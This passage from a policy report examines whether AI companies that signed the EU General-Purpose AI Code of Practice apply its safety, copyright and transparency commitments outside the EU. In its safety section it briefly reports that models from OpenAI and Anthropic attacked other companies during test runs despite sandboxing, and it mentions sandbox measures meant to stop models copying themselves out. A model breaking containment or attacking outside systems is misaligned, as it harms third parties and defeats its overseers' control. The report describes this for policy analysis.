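Signatories can also fall short worldwide. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was voluntary and had no territorial limit, so dropping it affected customers in every country.

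This makes the code more important for Anthropic than it was in 2025. Under Measure 4.2, Anthropic still promises to go ahead with developing, supplying or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Before February 2026, Anthropic's own policy could have explained a decision to hold back a dangerous model. If it held one back now, the code would be a more likely reason, although the company could also act out of caution or fear of liability. The code leaves Anthropic some discretion, since the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and the AI Office can only review them.

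The criteria are difficult to apply. According to AI News, Anthropic found it hard to determine when its advanced models had crossed the thresholds in its policy. The code requires the same kind of judgment, because signatories have to define measurable tiers and decide whether a model has reached them. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If OpenAI keeps to this cautious approach, it helps customers wherever they are.

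OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and restricts their outgoing connections by default. Yet cash.ch reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other companies during test runs. The attacks show that isolation failed at two companies that had signed the whole chapter. They do not by themselves prove a breach of the code's measure on sandboxes, which aims to stop models from copying themselves out. The tests took place before any sale to customers, so who was at risk did not depend on where the companies sell their models.

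## Checking the copyright practices

The copyright chapter is a better test of the code's influence than the safety chapter, but compliance with it is hard to check because signatories carry out most of its commitments out of public view, while collecting training data.

The chapter centers on an exception in EU copyright law. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of text or data) if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine them. According to Mondaq's *Text And Data Mining For AI Training*, lawful access includes access to anything freely available online. If a newspaper has reserved its rights, a company needs permission to mine its articles.

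### The five measures and when each one acts

| Measure | When it acts | How practice could differ by region | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Written policy | Throughout | The policy could leave out models not sold in the EU | A summary, if the company publishes one |
| 1.2 Lawful access | Crawling | Only through separate training data | Website logs, evidence in lawsuits |
| 1.3 Rights reservations | Crawling | Only through separate training data | Crawler documentation, website logs |
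| 1.4 Infringing output | Training, for safeguards built into the model; sale, for filters and terms of use | Filters and terms could vary by country | The model's answers, terms of use |
| 1.5 Complaints | After a rightsholder complains | The company could treat some countries' complaints better | The contact page, replies to complaints |

**Written policy.** Under Measure 1.1, signatories set out in a single document how they will carry out the other four measures, and assign responsibility for it within the company. A company could leave out a model built for one country, but it has no practical way to leave out a single flagship model trained for all its customers, because the policy has to cover the data used to train that model.

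**Lawful access.** Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls and other technical barriers, and to keep their crawlers away from piracy sites that European courts or authorities have identified. The paywall promise covers a subscription newspaper in São Paulo as well as one in Lisbon. Both promises apply during crawling, before the company chooses a market for its model.

The crawling commitments cover only crawlers that the signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. For downloaded datasets that somebody else collected, Peukert and Castets-Renard note only that EU copyright law still applies. Bristows' *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules* gives the example of LAION, which builds datasets that other organisations use for training. LAION does the copying, but the AI Act does not regulate it as a model developer. A signatory could therefore keep its crawling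 commitments everywhere and still train on material that a third party collected under looser rules.

**Rights reservations.** Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and to respect other machine-readable signals that standards bodies have adopted or that rightsholders widely use. They also promise to publish information about their crawlers and to notify rightsholders automatically when it changes, for example through a web feed. Such a feed is useful evidence because companies had little reason to offer one without the code.

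The crawling measures cover data collected for mining and training. Chatbots also fetch web pages to answer a user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and a signatory could argue that a crawler used only for this falls outside Measure 1.3. A website owner who sees a signatory's crawler ignore robots.txt therefore has to find out the crawler's purpose before concluding that the signatory breached the measure.

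**Infringing output.** Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act: Copyright compliance for GPAI model providers* notes that the AI Act has no requirements on what models produce, so signatories promise more here than the Act demands. It adds that some providers were already using relevant safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers. Filters could differ between countries, but safeguards trained into the model apply everywhere.

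Signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. They could answer Europeans first, although they also promise not to act arbitrarily. American companies often had a contact for copyright complaints long before the code, because US law shields online services from some liability if they name one. The code's procedure also covers complaints that a crawler ignored a reservation of rights.

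### Recital 106

The main legal argument that providers must follow EU copyright rules worldwide comes from a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy to comply with EU copyright law "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the model's training took place.

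The argument for taking the recital at face value is about fair competition. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that the recital is meant to prevent regulatory arbitrage. Without it, a company could train a model where the rules are loose, sell it in Europe, and gain an advantage over a rival that trained in France and respected every rights reservation.

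On this view, the EU is setting a condition for selling in its own market, not regulating copying in the United States. It sets conditions for imported toys in much the same way. Companies had plenty of warning that the EU might take this position. Freshfields' *The AI Act* (2024) told clients in April 2024 that the European mining rules might become relevant even to providers that trained only outside the EU.

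One of the two main objections is that copyright is territorial. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, notes that an activity such as training falls under the copyright law of the place where it happens, whereas the AI Act applies to any model available to users in the EU. If a company copies a Portuguese newspaper's articles in Virginia, American law decides whether the copying was legal. It is hard to see how a policy "to comply with" EU copyright law could cover an act to which that law does not apply.

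The other objection is that recitals help to interpret the articles of an EU law but lack their legal force. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) makes this point and adds that Article 53 does not mention training abroad. Bristows argues that recital 106 appears to add a new requirement, which a recital should not do.

These objections are strong against the claim that training in Virginia infringes EU copyright, but weaker against the claim that a provider's policy must cover that training. Article 53 requires a copyright policy from every provider that supplies the EU, wherever it is based. If the policy could ignore training abroad, this duty would mean very little for the many large developers that train in the United States. The article is unclear on this point, and recitals are meant to clarify unclear articles. The policy probably has to respect European rights reservations wherever the crawling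 and training happen, though a court could disagree.

This reading would leave enforcement with the AI Office. The Office could fine a provider whose policy ignored reservations, but the Portuguese newspaper would not gain the right to sue over copying in Virginia.

The dispute matters less for signatories than for other providers. Signatories have promised to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, with no exception for crawlers that run outside Europe, and that commitment holds even if the recital has no effect. The recital would still matter for third-party datasets, which the crawling measures leave out, and for companies such as Meta that did not sign. It also makes the code's effect harder to identify, because if Google respects European rights reservations when it trains in the United States, it may be following the Act's recital rather than the code.

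### What the courts have decided so far

No court seems to have ruled directly on recital 106. The main territorial issue in the 2025 and 2026 cases has been whether training and output are separate acts, each governed by the law of the place where it happens.

During the trial of the British case *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the photo agency dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The judgment does not bind EU courts, but the case shows how a developer can put training beyond the reach of a country's copyright law by doing it elsewhere.

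The same issue came up at the Court of Justice of the EU in *Like Company v Google Ireland*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, claims that Google's chatbot (Bard, later Gemini) infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. At the hearing on 10 March 2026, Google argued that Hungarian law might apply to the chatbot's answers but could not apply in the place where training happened. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, suggested that the Court might have to look at the whole chain of actions leading to an infringement.

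Google's lawyers replied that copyright consists of different rights, and that courts have to analyse copying and distribution separately. Guadamuz agrees. He argues that training may be lawful where it happens, and that a chatbot's answer may have no connection to the training, since chatbots often draw on pages they have just retrieved from the web.

If the Court treated training and output as one act, EU copyright law could reach training in Virginia for any model that answers Europeans. Companies would then have a strong reason to respect European rights reservations in all their training worldwide, whether or not they had signed the code. If the acts are separate, only the AI Act and the code could give them such a reason.

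Szpunar (2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*) advised the Court on 3 November not to answer the questions about training. He found no support for the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He also does not regard training as an online use of a press publication, the kind of use the publisher's right covers. He still discusses the training questions, including whether EU law can protect against training outside the EU, but cautions that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. If the Court takes his advice, its judgment will not settle the dispute over recital 106.

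As of 27 November 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation. In *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, Landauro and Foo (2026) expect a ruling in the coming months and note that the Court follows most of its advisers' opinions.

#### What the opinion means for the code's measures

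If the Court follows Szpunar on training, rights reservations will become more important. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that Szpunar thinks the mining exception in principle allows training on protected works if the company has lawful access and the rightsholder has made no appropriate reservation. Companies could then train on most of the public web, and a publisher that objected would have to rely on its reservation.

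What counts as a reservation would also matter more. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) says that Szpunar's reasoning supports reservations written in ordinary language in a website's terms. The council has an interest in that conclusion. If the Court agreed, a signatory whose crawlers obeyed every robots.txt file could still infringe EU copyright by ignoring a reservation in a site's terms. The signatory could also treat Europe differently in a new way, by having software read the terms of European sites but not Brazilian ones.

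Szpunar's view of chatbot answers affects Measure 1.4. He thinks that an answer can infringe a publisher's right if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* explains that the provider is responsible if such reuse is built into its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. This gives every chatbot provider in the EU a reason to install safeguards, so safeguards that appear after November 2026 will be weaker evidence that the code is working.

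Like Company's own example probably fails this test. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Asked for a summary, Gemini gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. Szpunar doubts that the answer kept the article's recognisable expression, and he thinks Google seems to have appropriate safeguards. The Hungarian court still has to decide on the facts.

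The publisher's right in this case belongs only to press publishers established in an EU member state. A newspaper in São Paulo could not have brought the same claim, although its journalists' articles would normally have copyright protection in Europe. A company that protected European newspapers better than Brazilian ones might therefore still be following the law.

EU law may also reach some services that are not aimed at Europeans. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* notes that whether recent EU legislation applies tends to depend on which public a service targets, but that Szpunar went further in *Grand Production*, an earlier case about online television. He thought EU copyright law could apply to a retransmission available in the EU even if the original broadcast was meant for viewers elsewhere. On that approach, a signatory that offered an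 unfiltered chatbot for Brazil would be safer if it blocked access from Europe.

### Published policies and the taskforce

A published summary of a signatory's copyright policy would be the easiest way to see whether the policy is limited to the EU. But Measure 1.1 only encourages signatories to publish one, and the Commission's list of signatories does not show which ones have. For most of the largest signatories, it is therefore unclear from public evidence whether the policy covers only models sold in the EU or every model the company trains.

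There is weak evidence that Google had not published a copyright policy by March 2026. *First AI case on copyright* (2026), a personal blog's account of the Luxembourg hearing, reports that somebody mentioned this in court. The blog wrongly treats publication as an obligation, so even if the report is accurate, it does not show that Google broke a commitment. Google may well have a full policy that it gives only to the AI Office.

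OpenAI signed the whole code, but its statement of 31 July 2026 on how its work supports the code does not mention copyright, the subject of one of the code's three chapters. OpenAI describes the code there as a shared framework for "transparency, safety, and security". The statement therefore does not explain how the company carries out its copyright commitments, in Europe or elsewhere. This omission does not show that OpenAI is neglecting them. Rightsholders have sued the company in several countries, which gives it good reason to avoid public statements about copyright that opponents could quote.

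The European Publishers Council argues that publishers generally find it hard to enforce their rights when they cannot establish whether and how a company has used their journalism. Szpunar's opinion, for example, set the training questions aside partly for lack of evidence that Google had used Like Company's articles. Every provider must publish a summary of its training content, including the measures it took to respect reservations. This summary may give publishers a better starting point than the optional policy summaries.

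The Signatory Taskforce met to discuss copyright on 13 March 2026, three days after the hearing in *Like Company*. The Office and the signatories were therefore discussing the chapter while the law behind it was still in dispute, but this does not show that they agreed on anything. A summary of the taskforce's work would be most useful if it revealed whether signatories apply the crawling measures to all their training or only to models they intend to sell in the EU. An agreed list of reservation signals beyond robots.txt would also help, because outsiders could then test whether crawlers respect each one.

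### What the crawler pages promise

Companies tell website owners more about their crawlers than about their copyright policies. OpenAI published instructions for blocking its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. In September 2023, Google introduced Google-Extended, a robots.txt setting that lets a site block the use of its content for Gemini and stay in Google's search results. Anthropic and Amazon also named their crawlers, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot, and said before the code existed that they follow robots.txt.

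These promises are addressed to website owners in general. A Brazilian newspaper can block GPTBot with the same two lines of text as a Portuguese one. According to Landauro and Foo, a Google spokesperson responded to Szpunar's opinion by saying that the company's "extensive publisher controls" let rightsholders opt out. The spokesperson did not limit this to Europeans, even though the case was about European law.

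The basic practice therefore probably applies worldwide, but the code did not cause it. The EU's copyright directive might have played some part, since it introduced rights reservations in 2019. Other causes are at least as plausible, including lawsuits in the United States and the custom of following robots.txt, which search engines adopted in the 1990s.

Mistral AI is a less clear case. In 2025, the company stated in its documentation that its MistralAI-User crawler fetched pages when somebody asked its chatbot a question, and that it did not use the crawler to collect training data. A website owner could block that crawler and still not know how to keep a site out of Mistral's training data. If Mistral has since documented a training crawler, the code is more likely to be the reason than it is for OpenAI or Google, because Mistral had less of an existing practice to build on.

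Changes made after July 2025 are the best place to look for the code's influence. A researcher could compare saved copies of each company's crawler page from before and after the code, looking for:

- a web feed or similar way to receive notice of changes;
- support for reservation signals other than robots.txt, such as information embedded in an image file;
- a contact for complaints about crawling, as opposed to complaints about copied material.

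If a feature appeared only at signatories, on a page for website owners everywhere, that would be good evidence that the code had caused a worldwide practice. If the company offered the feature only to European rightsholders, that would suggest the practice was limited to the EU.

Search engines complicate the comparison. Peukert and Castets-Renard encourage signatories that run one, such as Google and Microsoft, to ensure that a site's reservation against training does not hurt the site in search results. According to Landauro and Foo, the European Publishers Council thinks that publishers should not have to choose between visibility in search and protecting their rights. A publisher that allows crawling under that pressure has not reserved its rights, so the signatory can use its articles and still keep its promise.

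### Testing crawlers and answers

Researchers can use website logs to check whether a company's crawlers behave as its crawler page promises. There seems to be no published test that compares how signatories' crawlers treat European sites and sites elsewhere, but one would not be hard to design. A researcher could set up similar websites with Portuguese and Brazilian addresses, give them identical robots.txt files that forbid training crawlers, and record every visit for several months.

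If GPTBot obeyed the file on the Portuguese site and repeatedly ignored it on the Brazilian one, that would be strong evidence of different treatment. If it visited neither site, the researcher would learn very little, because crawlers skip many small sites anyway. The researcher would need control pages that allow crawling, to see whether the crawler visits the sites at all. The test should include Meta's and xAI's crawlers for comparison.

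It is also hard to identify who is behind a crawler. Anybody can label a crawler "GPTBot", so a log entry with that name could come from an impostor. Researchers can check the visitor's network address against the ranges that some companies publish. But a company could also collect data through a contractor under another name, which would be a breach if the contractor was crawling on its behalf and ignored robots.txt. Logs are therefore more useful for showing that a company was impersonated than for proving that a signatory never ignored robots.txt.

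A second kind of test checks whether the content is in the model. The researcher could put an invented fact on a forbidden page, such as a festival that does not exist, and later ask the model about it with web search turned off. If the model described the festival correctly, a copy of the page had probably reached the training data. The test would not show who made the copy, since a third party might have collected the page and passed it on. The LAION example shows the same gap in the crawling measures.

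A chatbot's answers are easier to test. Researchers in Portugal and Brazil could ask the same chatbot for the text of a recent novel and compare how much it reproduced over many attempts. Hong, reporting on the Luxembourg hearing for Courthouse News, writes that Google's lawyer acknowledged that statistical systems cannot rule out reproducing existing text, although he said there was no evidence this had happened to the articles in the case. A single copied passage in Brazil could therefore be an accident, but if the chatbot refused to give passages in Portugal that it gave freely in Brazil, that would suggest a regional filter.

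Even a clear regional difference might not come from the code. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. If ChatGPT now refused to print a song's lyrics in Germany but printed them in Brazil, the judgment would be a better explanation than the code's copyright commitment, which covers all kinds of protected works throughout the EU. A filter that also covered novels and news articles across Europe, and that started soon after July 2025, would be stronger evidence that the code was the cause.

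Terms of use are the easiest of the copyright measures to compare, but the least informative. OpenAI has kept separate terms for customers in Europe, but both these and its general terms have forbidden customers to infringe other people's rights. Most online services had a similar rule long before the code, so finding it in a signatory's Brazilian terms is almost no evidence that the company extended a European commitment to Brazil.

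## Checking the transparency practices

The transparency chapter requires signatories to provide their documentation only to the AI Office and to companies that build for the EU market, which limits how much outsiders can check their compliance.

### What signatories write down

The transparency chapter has one commitment, with three measures. Under Measure 1.1, signatories have documentation ready when they place a model on the market, then update it and keep the old versions. Measure 1.2 sets out who can obtain the documentation. Under Measure 1.3, signatories check the documentation's quality, protect it from unintended changes and keep it as evidence of compliance.

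The chapter's appendix contains a template called the Model Documentation Form. According to AGORA's copy, signatories must record all the information the Form asks for but can choose their own format, so a company can keep its commitment without filling in the Form. The table condenses the Form and the AI Act annexes on which the Form is based.

| Information | AI Office, if it asks | Companies building on the model |
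|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, acceptable-use policy, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Release dates and ways of distributing the model | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, size, types of input and output | Yes | Yes |
| What a product needs in order to run the model | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data, how the provider chose it, checks for bias | Yes | Only if necessary |
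| Main design choices in training | Yes | Only if necessary |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Only if necessary |

"Necessary" means that the company needs the information to understand what the model can do in its product, or to meet its own duties under the Act. The signatory can refuse to reveal trade secrets. It normally has 14 days to answer such a request, while the AI Office sets the deadline for each request it makes.

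National authorities in the EU can also obtain documentation, but only through the AI Office and only when they strictly need it, for example to check recruitment software that one company built on another company's model. A Brazilian regulator can't obtain it this way and would have to rely on Brazilian law.

On the Form, the provider gives the date it first released the model anywhere and the date it placed the model on the EU market. The AI Office can compare these dates to see whether customers elsewhere had the model first. They are among the few things a signatory records under the code about supply outside the EU.

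A signatory can have a legitimate reason for not having a document. If it fine-tunes another company's model and so becomes the provider of the modified version, it has to document only its modification. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirements if they publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use, and if the model does not pose systemic risk. Mistral AI and Pleias release open models, so either company may have no documentation to share for some of them. Customers lose less with open models, since anyone in Brazil or Portugal can download and examine them.

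### Why most of the evidence stays private

Signatories do not have to publish their documentation, and the Act requires those who receive it to respect trade secrets. The absence of documentation on a signatory's website is therefore not evidence of a breach.

The exception is the contact information for requests, which signatories must publish, normally on their websites. A researcher could check all 22 signatories for this in an afternoon. A signatory that had placed a non-exempt model on the market and published no contact information would probably be in breach, but the omission would affect its European and Brazilian customers equally.

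#### Requesting documentation from Brazil

OpenAI provides this contact through an "EU AI Act Reporting Form" on its help page about the AI Act. The company lists two purposes for the form. One is "EU Customer Support", which includes requests for model documentation. The other is complaints about its compliance with the code's copyright chapter, and OpenAI does not mention EU customers in describing this purpose. This difference matches the code's rules on who can use each procedure.

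OpenAI's label suggests that the documentation is meant for European customers, but this is weak evidence of an EU-only practice because anyone can open the page and OpenAI does not say it will turn away customers from other countries.

A researcher could settle this with an experiment. Two software companies, one selling in Portugal and one only in Brazil, would request the same documentation on the same model, and the researcher would compare the answers and response times. If the Brazilian company got the same documents within 14 days, OpenAI would be going beyond its promise. If OpenAI refused and cited the company's location, that would be direct evidence of EU-only practice, though not of a breach. The researcher would have to repeat the test with other signatories, since their support staff may handle requests differently, and should compare their terms for business customers in both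 countries. A clause that promised documentation only to customers in the EU would be better evidence than the label on a form.

Even if both companies got the same answer, their legal positions would differ. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company that builds on a model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the model's provider has broken the Act. The company selling only in Brazil has no such right, so it would have to rely on its contract or OpenAI's goodwill.

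The same help page also describes OpenAI's watermarks for AI-generated content, and API customers can switch on text watermarking for their projects. OpenAI links its text detector to the separate EU code on AI-generated content. These tools may well be available worldwide, but they are not evidence of how OpenAI applies the General-Purpose AI Code.

### Public summaries of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act, not the code, requires providers to publish a summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* describes transparency about training data, including data protected by law, as one of the summary's aims. The Commission's FAQ confirms that open-source models are not exempt. The later deadline for older models, 2 August 2027, also applies to the summary.

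#### When signatories published them

Signing the code did not lead the largest companies to publish summaries of their training data promptly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from December 2025, criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI for releasing GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 without meaningful summaries, although all three had signed. Open Future is a think tank that campaigns for more openness, but Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* also reported, in March 2026, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries.

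OpenAI published two training-content summaries days before fines became possible on 2 August 2026. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Both are first versions. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the summary for that model was more than half a year late.

The best count comes from AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which searches for the summaries and grades them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count as of 7 August. By 2 December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, as well as 46 models that had no summary but needed one in the lab's preliminary view. The lab does not mark which companies signed the code, so the table adds that information.

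| Signatory | Summaries found | Models without one |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral AI | 5 | 2 |
| Google | 2 | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 |
| Bria AI | 2 | 1 |
| Pleias | 2 | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 |
| Cohere | 1 | 3 |
| Black Forest Labs | 1 | 4 |
| Aleph Alpha, Domyn, Fastweb | 1 each | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | 4 |
| Almawave | 0 | 3 |
| WRITER | 0 | 2 |
| ServiceNow | 0 | 1 |
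| AI Studio Delta, Dweve, LINAGORA, Open Hippo | 0 | 0 |

All seven signatories that probably have systemic-risk models had published at least one summary by December. The lab could find no summaries under the names of eight of the 22 signatories, although one of the eight, LINAGORA, leads OpenLLM France, a project that has published two.

All 46 models without a summary belong to signatories, probably because of which companies the lab checked. Alibaba and Moonshot AI appear on neither list, and in August AIAL had found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The list of missing summaries therefore cannot show whether signatories comply more or less often than other companies.

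The figures for individual companies are also uncertain. Google sometimes publishes one document for a whole family of models, so some of its 14 missing summaries may exist in another form. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab notes that this would be acceptable if Luna were the base model for Sol, but thinks the two may need separate summaries. Microsoft's total is high partly because it covered old models, such as Phi-1 from 2023, a year before it had to.

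By December the lab had also found summaries from non-signatories, including Meta, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. If the code had been the main reason for publishing, signatories should have started much earlier than the others, but most of the large ones did not. The threat of fines explains the timing better. The AI Office's requests for information in late August probably helped too, since many went to companies that had not published a summary.

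#### What the summaries contain

In August AIAL found that most summaries deserved about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers stated that they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version. No provider named the individual websites it had crawled, although the template calls for them. Some providers, such as Mistral AI, did not name their crawlers, so a publisher could not tell from the summary which ones to block.

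These grades are based on the lab's own reading of the Act, and a regulator might be more lenient, but they are still useful for comparing companies. The best grades went to small developers, including the signatory Pleias, which got the top grade in both categories for one of its summaries. Meta's three summaries each got a C and a D+, as did most of Anthropic's. Large developers that signed the code do not seem to have written better summaries than those that did not.

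#### Whether the summaries count outside the EU

Slaughter and May's *Just in time* explains that providers must publish the summary on their official website and on all the model's public distribution channels by the time they place the model on the EU market. A company could block visitors from outside the EU, but it would gain nothing from doing so. OpenAI publishes its summaries as ordinary PDF files. They are equally hard to find inside and outside the EU, because the company links them from its help page on the AI Act and not from the models' own documentation.

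The contents are also valid wherever the provider sells the model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its disclosures about training data apply to the model and all later releases in its lifecycle, and does not mention territory. A Brazilian publisher can therefore use the summary to judge whether its articles might be in the training data. The summary's legal status is European, though. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider, and the Act does not require OpenAI to publish a summary for a model that it keeps out of the EU.

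A developer may publish a training-data summary because of Californian rather than EU law, as both require one. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces both requirements partly to academics who campaigned for data disclosures that would work like nutrition labels on food. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* reports that since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind generative AI that they offer to the public. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and lists twelve kinds of information, including whether the data is under copyright and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

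Neither kind of summary results from the code, and a reader can usually tell the two apart by their format. Summaries that follow the AI Office's template, as OpenAI's do, exist because of the Act. A shorter statement about datasets on an American company's website is more likely to exist because of California law.

Other regulators may also lead companies to disclose more. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* reported in October 2026 that ten developers had made, or agreed to make, changes to their data protection practices for Britain's privacy regulator. Six of them have signed the code, but four, including Meta and DeepSeek, have not. If these companies start telling users outside the EU more about personal data in training, the British commitments would explain this better than the code.

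### Two studies that score transparency

Two studies score the public transparency of AI companies or their models, and both allow a comparison between signatories and others.

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each recording whether the company discloses a particular fact. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The researchers asked the companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not.

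Eight of the 13 companies had signed the code, counting xAI. They averaged about 45 points and the other five about 34, a difference of 11.2. Most of the difference came from disclosures in the index's downstream category, such as usage policies.

The gap depends heavily on IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points. Without WRITER as well, the remaining six signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI) average about 32, slightly below the non-signatories. IBM and WRITER sell mainly to businesses, and such companies generally scored well. Nationality may also contribute to the gap, since American companies scored slightly higher than others, and seven of the eight signatories are American, compared with two of the five non-signatories.

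Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's transparency mostly reflects how much priority the company gives it, not outside pressure. This suggests that the code had little effect on the scores. The researchers also finished scoring before October 2025, less than three months after the code came out, so it had little time to affect them.

Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Mistral AI 37, while Meta, which did not sign the code, lost 29. The researchers changed many of the indicators, so part of the fall may come from the new test. But if signing the code had quickly made companies more open, at least some of these five signatories should have improved.

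The other study is a benchmark for German public authorities choosing a language model. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models for Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing and identity-document company. They assessed the models' performance on office tasks, hallucinations, energy use and handling of political values. They also used a fixed set of questions to assess how transparent the models' providers are.

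Eighteen of the models came from signatories and 21 from non-signatories. Signatories had a mean transparency score of 27.6, compared with 26.3 for non-signatories, but scored lower on training data and computing power. With groups this small, a difference of 1.3 points is too small to show an effect of signing.

The two results are fairly consistent. Signatories tell the public somewhat more about how customers may use their models, but no more, or even less, about how they made them. The code may contribute to this pattern by letting signatories give facts about data and computing power to the AI Office privately. A more likely explanation is that companies regard these facts as valuable secrets, as they did before the code. The benchmark dates from June 2026, just before many of the training-content summaries appeared, so a new round might give higher scores for training data.

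#### Why the scores do not measure worldwide practice

Neither study measures whether a company treats customers inside and outside the EU the same way. Both score public information, which people in every country can read. Suppose one signatory published a lot but gave its private documentation only to European customers, while another published nothing but answered requests from Brazil within 14 days. The first would score much higher, although the second applied the code more widely.

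The index scores don't measure compliance, so a company's score is weak evidence of whether it follows a particular rule, and even weaker evidence of where it does. IBM came first by a wide margin, yet AIAL could not find a training-content summary for any of the four IBM models that it thinks need one. IBM may have disclosed much of the same information in another format.

### What the regulator can see

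#### Dialogues and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office knows much more than the public. According to the European Commission, the office has been receiving information from providers of the most advanced models and holding technical talks with them since August 2025. The Commission adds that most of these providers have signed the code and are putting it into practice. The Commission promotes the code, but it has also seen documents that outsiders have not.

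Members of the Signatory Taskforce, the AI Office's voluntary forum for signatories, could agree on points that the transparency chapter leaves open, such as which circumstances are exceptional enough to justify missing the 14-day limit. They could also agree to answer requests from companies outside the EU.

If taskforce members adopted a common practice after a meeting and non-signatories did not, the code would be a likely reason. The taskforce's known work so far includes a meeting on copyright in March 2026, but there seems to be no public record of an agreement about customers outside the EU.

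Before August 2026, the AI Office relied largely on information that companies chose to share. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model. The British AI Security Institute, the only public authority that had tested Mythos directly, therefore had better access to a signatory's most advanced model than the regulator that supervises the code.

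#### The requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which must be a mistake because Euractiv and Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) had both reported them by 26 August. According to Borak, the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

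The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety advice from outsiders. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. A company that got no request may therefore have been more open with the AI Office than one that did.

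The larger set of requests concerned copyright and the training-content summaries. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent them to companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks, but Euractiv reports that meeting one of these criteria was enough. If Euractiv is right, IBM, Almawave, WRITER and ServiceNow are plausible recipients, since AIAL found no summary from any of them.

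Companies have to answer the Commission's formal requests. If a company does not, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that as well. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could reveal more about worldwide practice than the formal requests, because an employee would know whether the company kept a separate procedure for customers outside the EU.

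The requests are unlikely to answer that question, because they concern only compliance with the Act. The AI Office might learn by chance that a signatory refuses such customers, but it would have no reason to object and could be bound by confidentiality. Published decisions will probably also leave out commercial details because of confidentiality.

There seem to be no published findings yet. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies and that the requests did not establish any breach. In early December, AIAL described the AI Office's inquiry into the training-content summaries as still under way. A finding against a signatory would show that it had failed to comply in the EU. If the finding concerned a public summary, it would also mean that readers in every other country had gone without that document.

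## Models withheld from the EU and models not yet released

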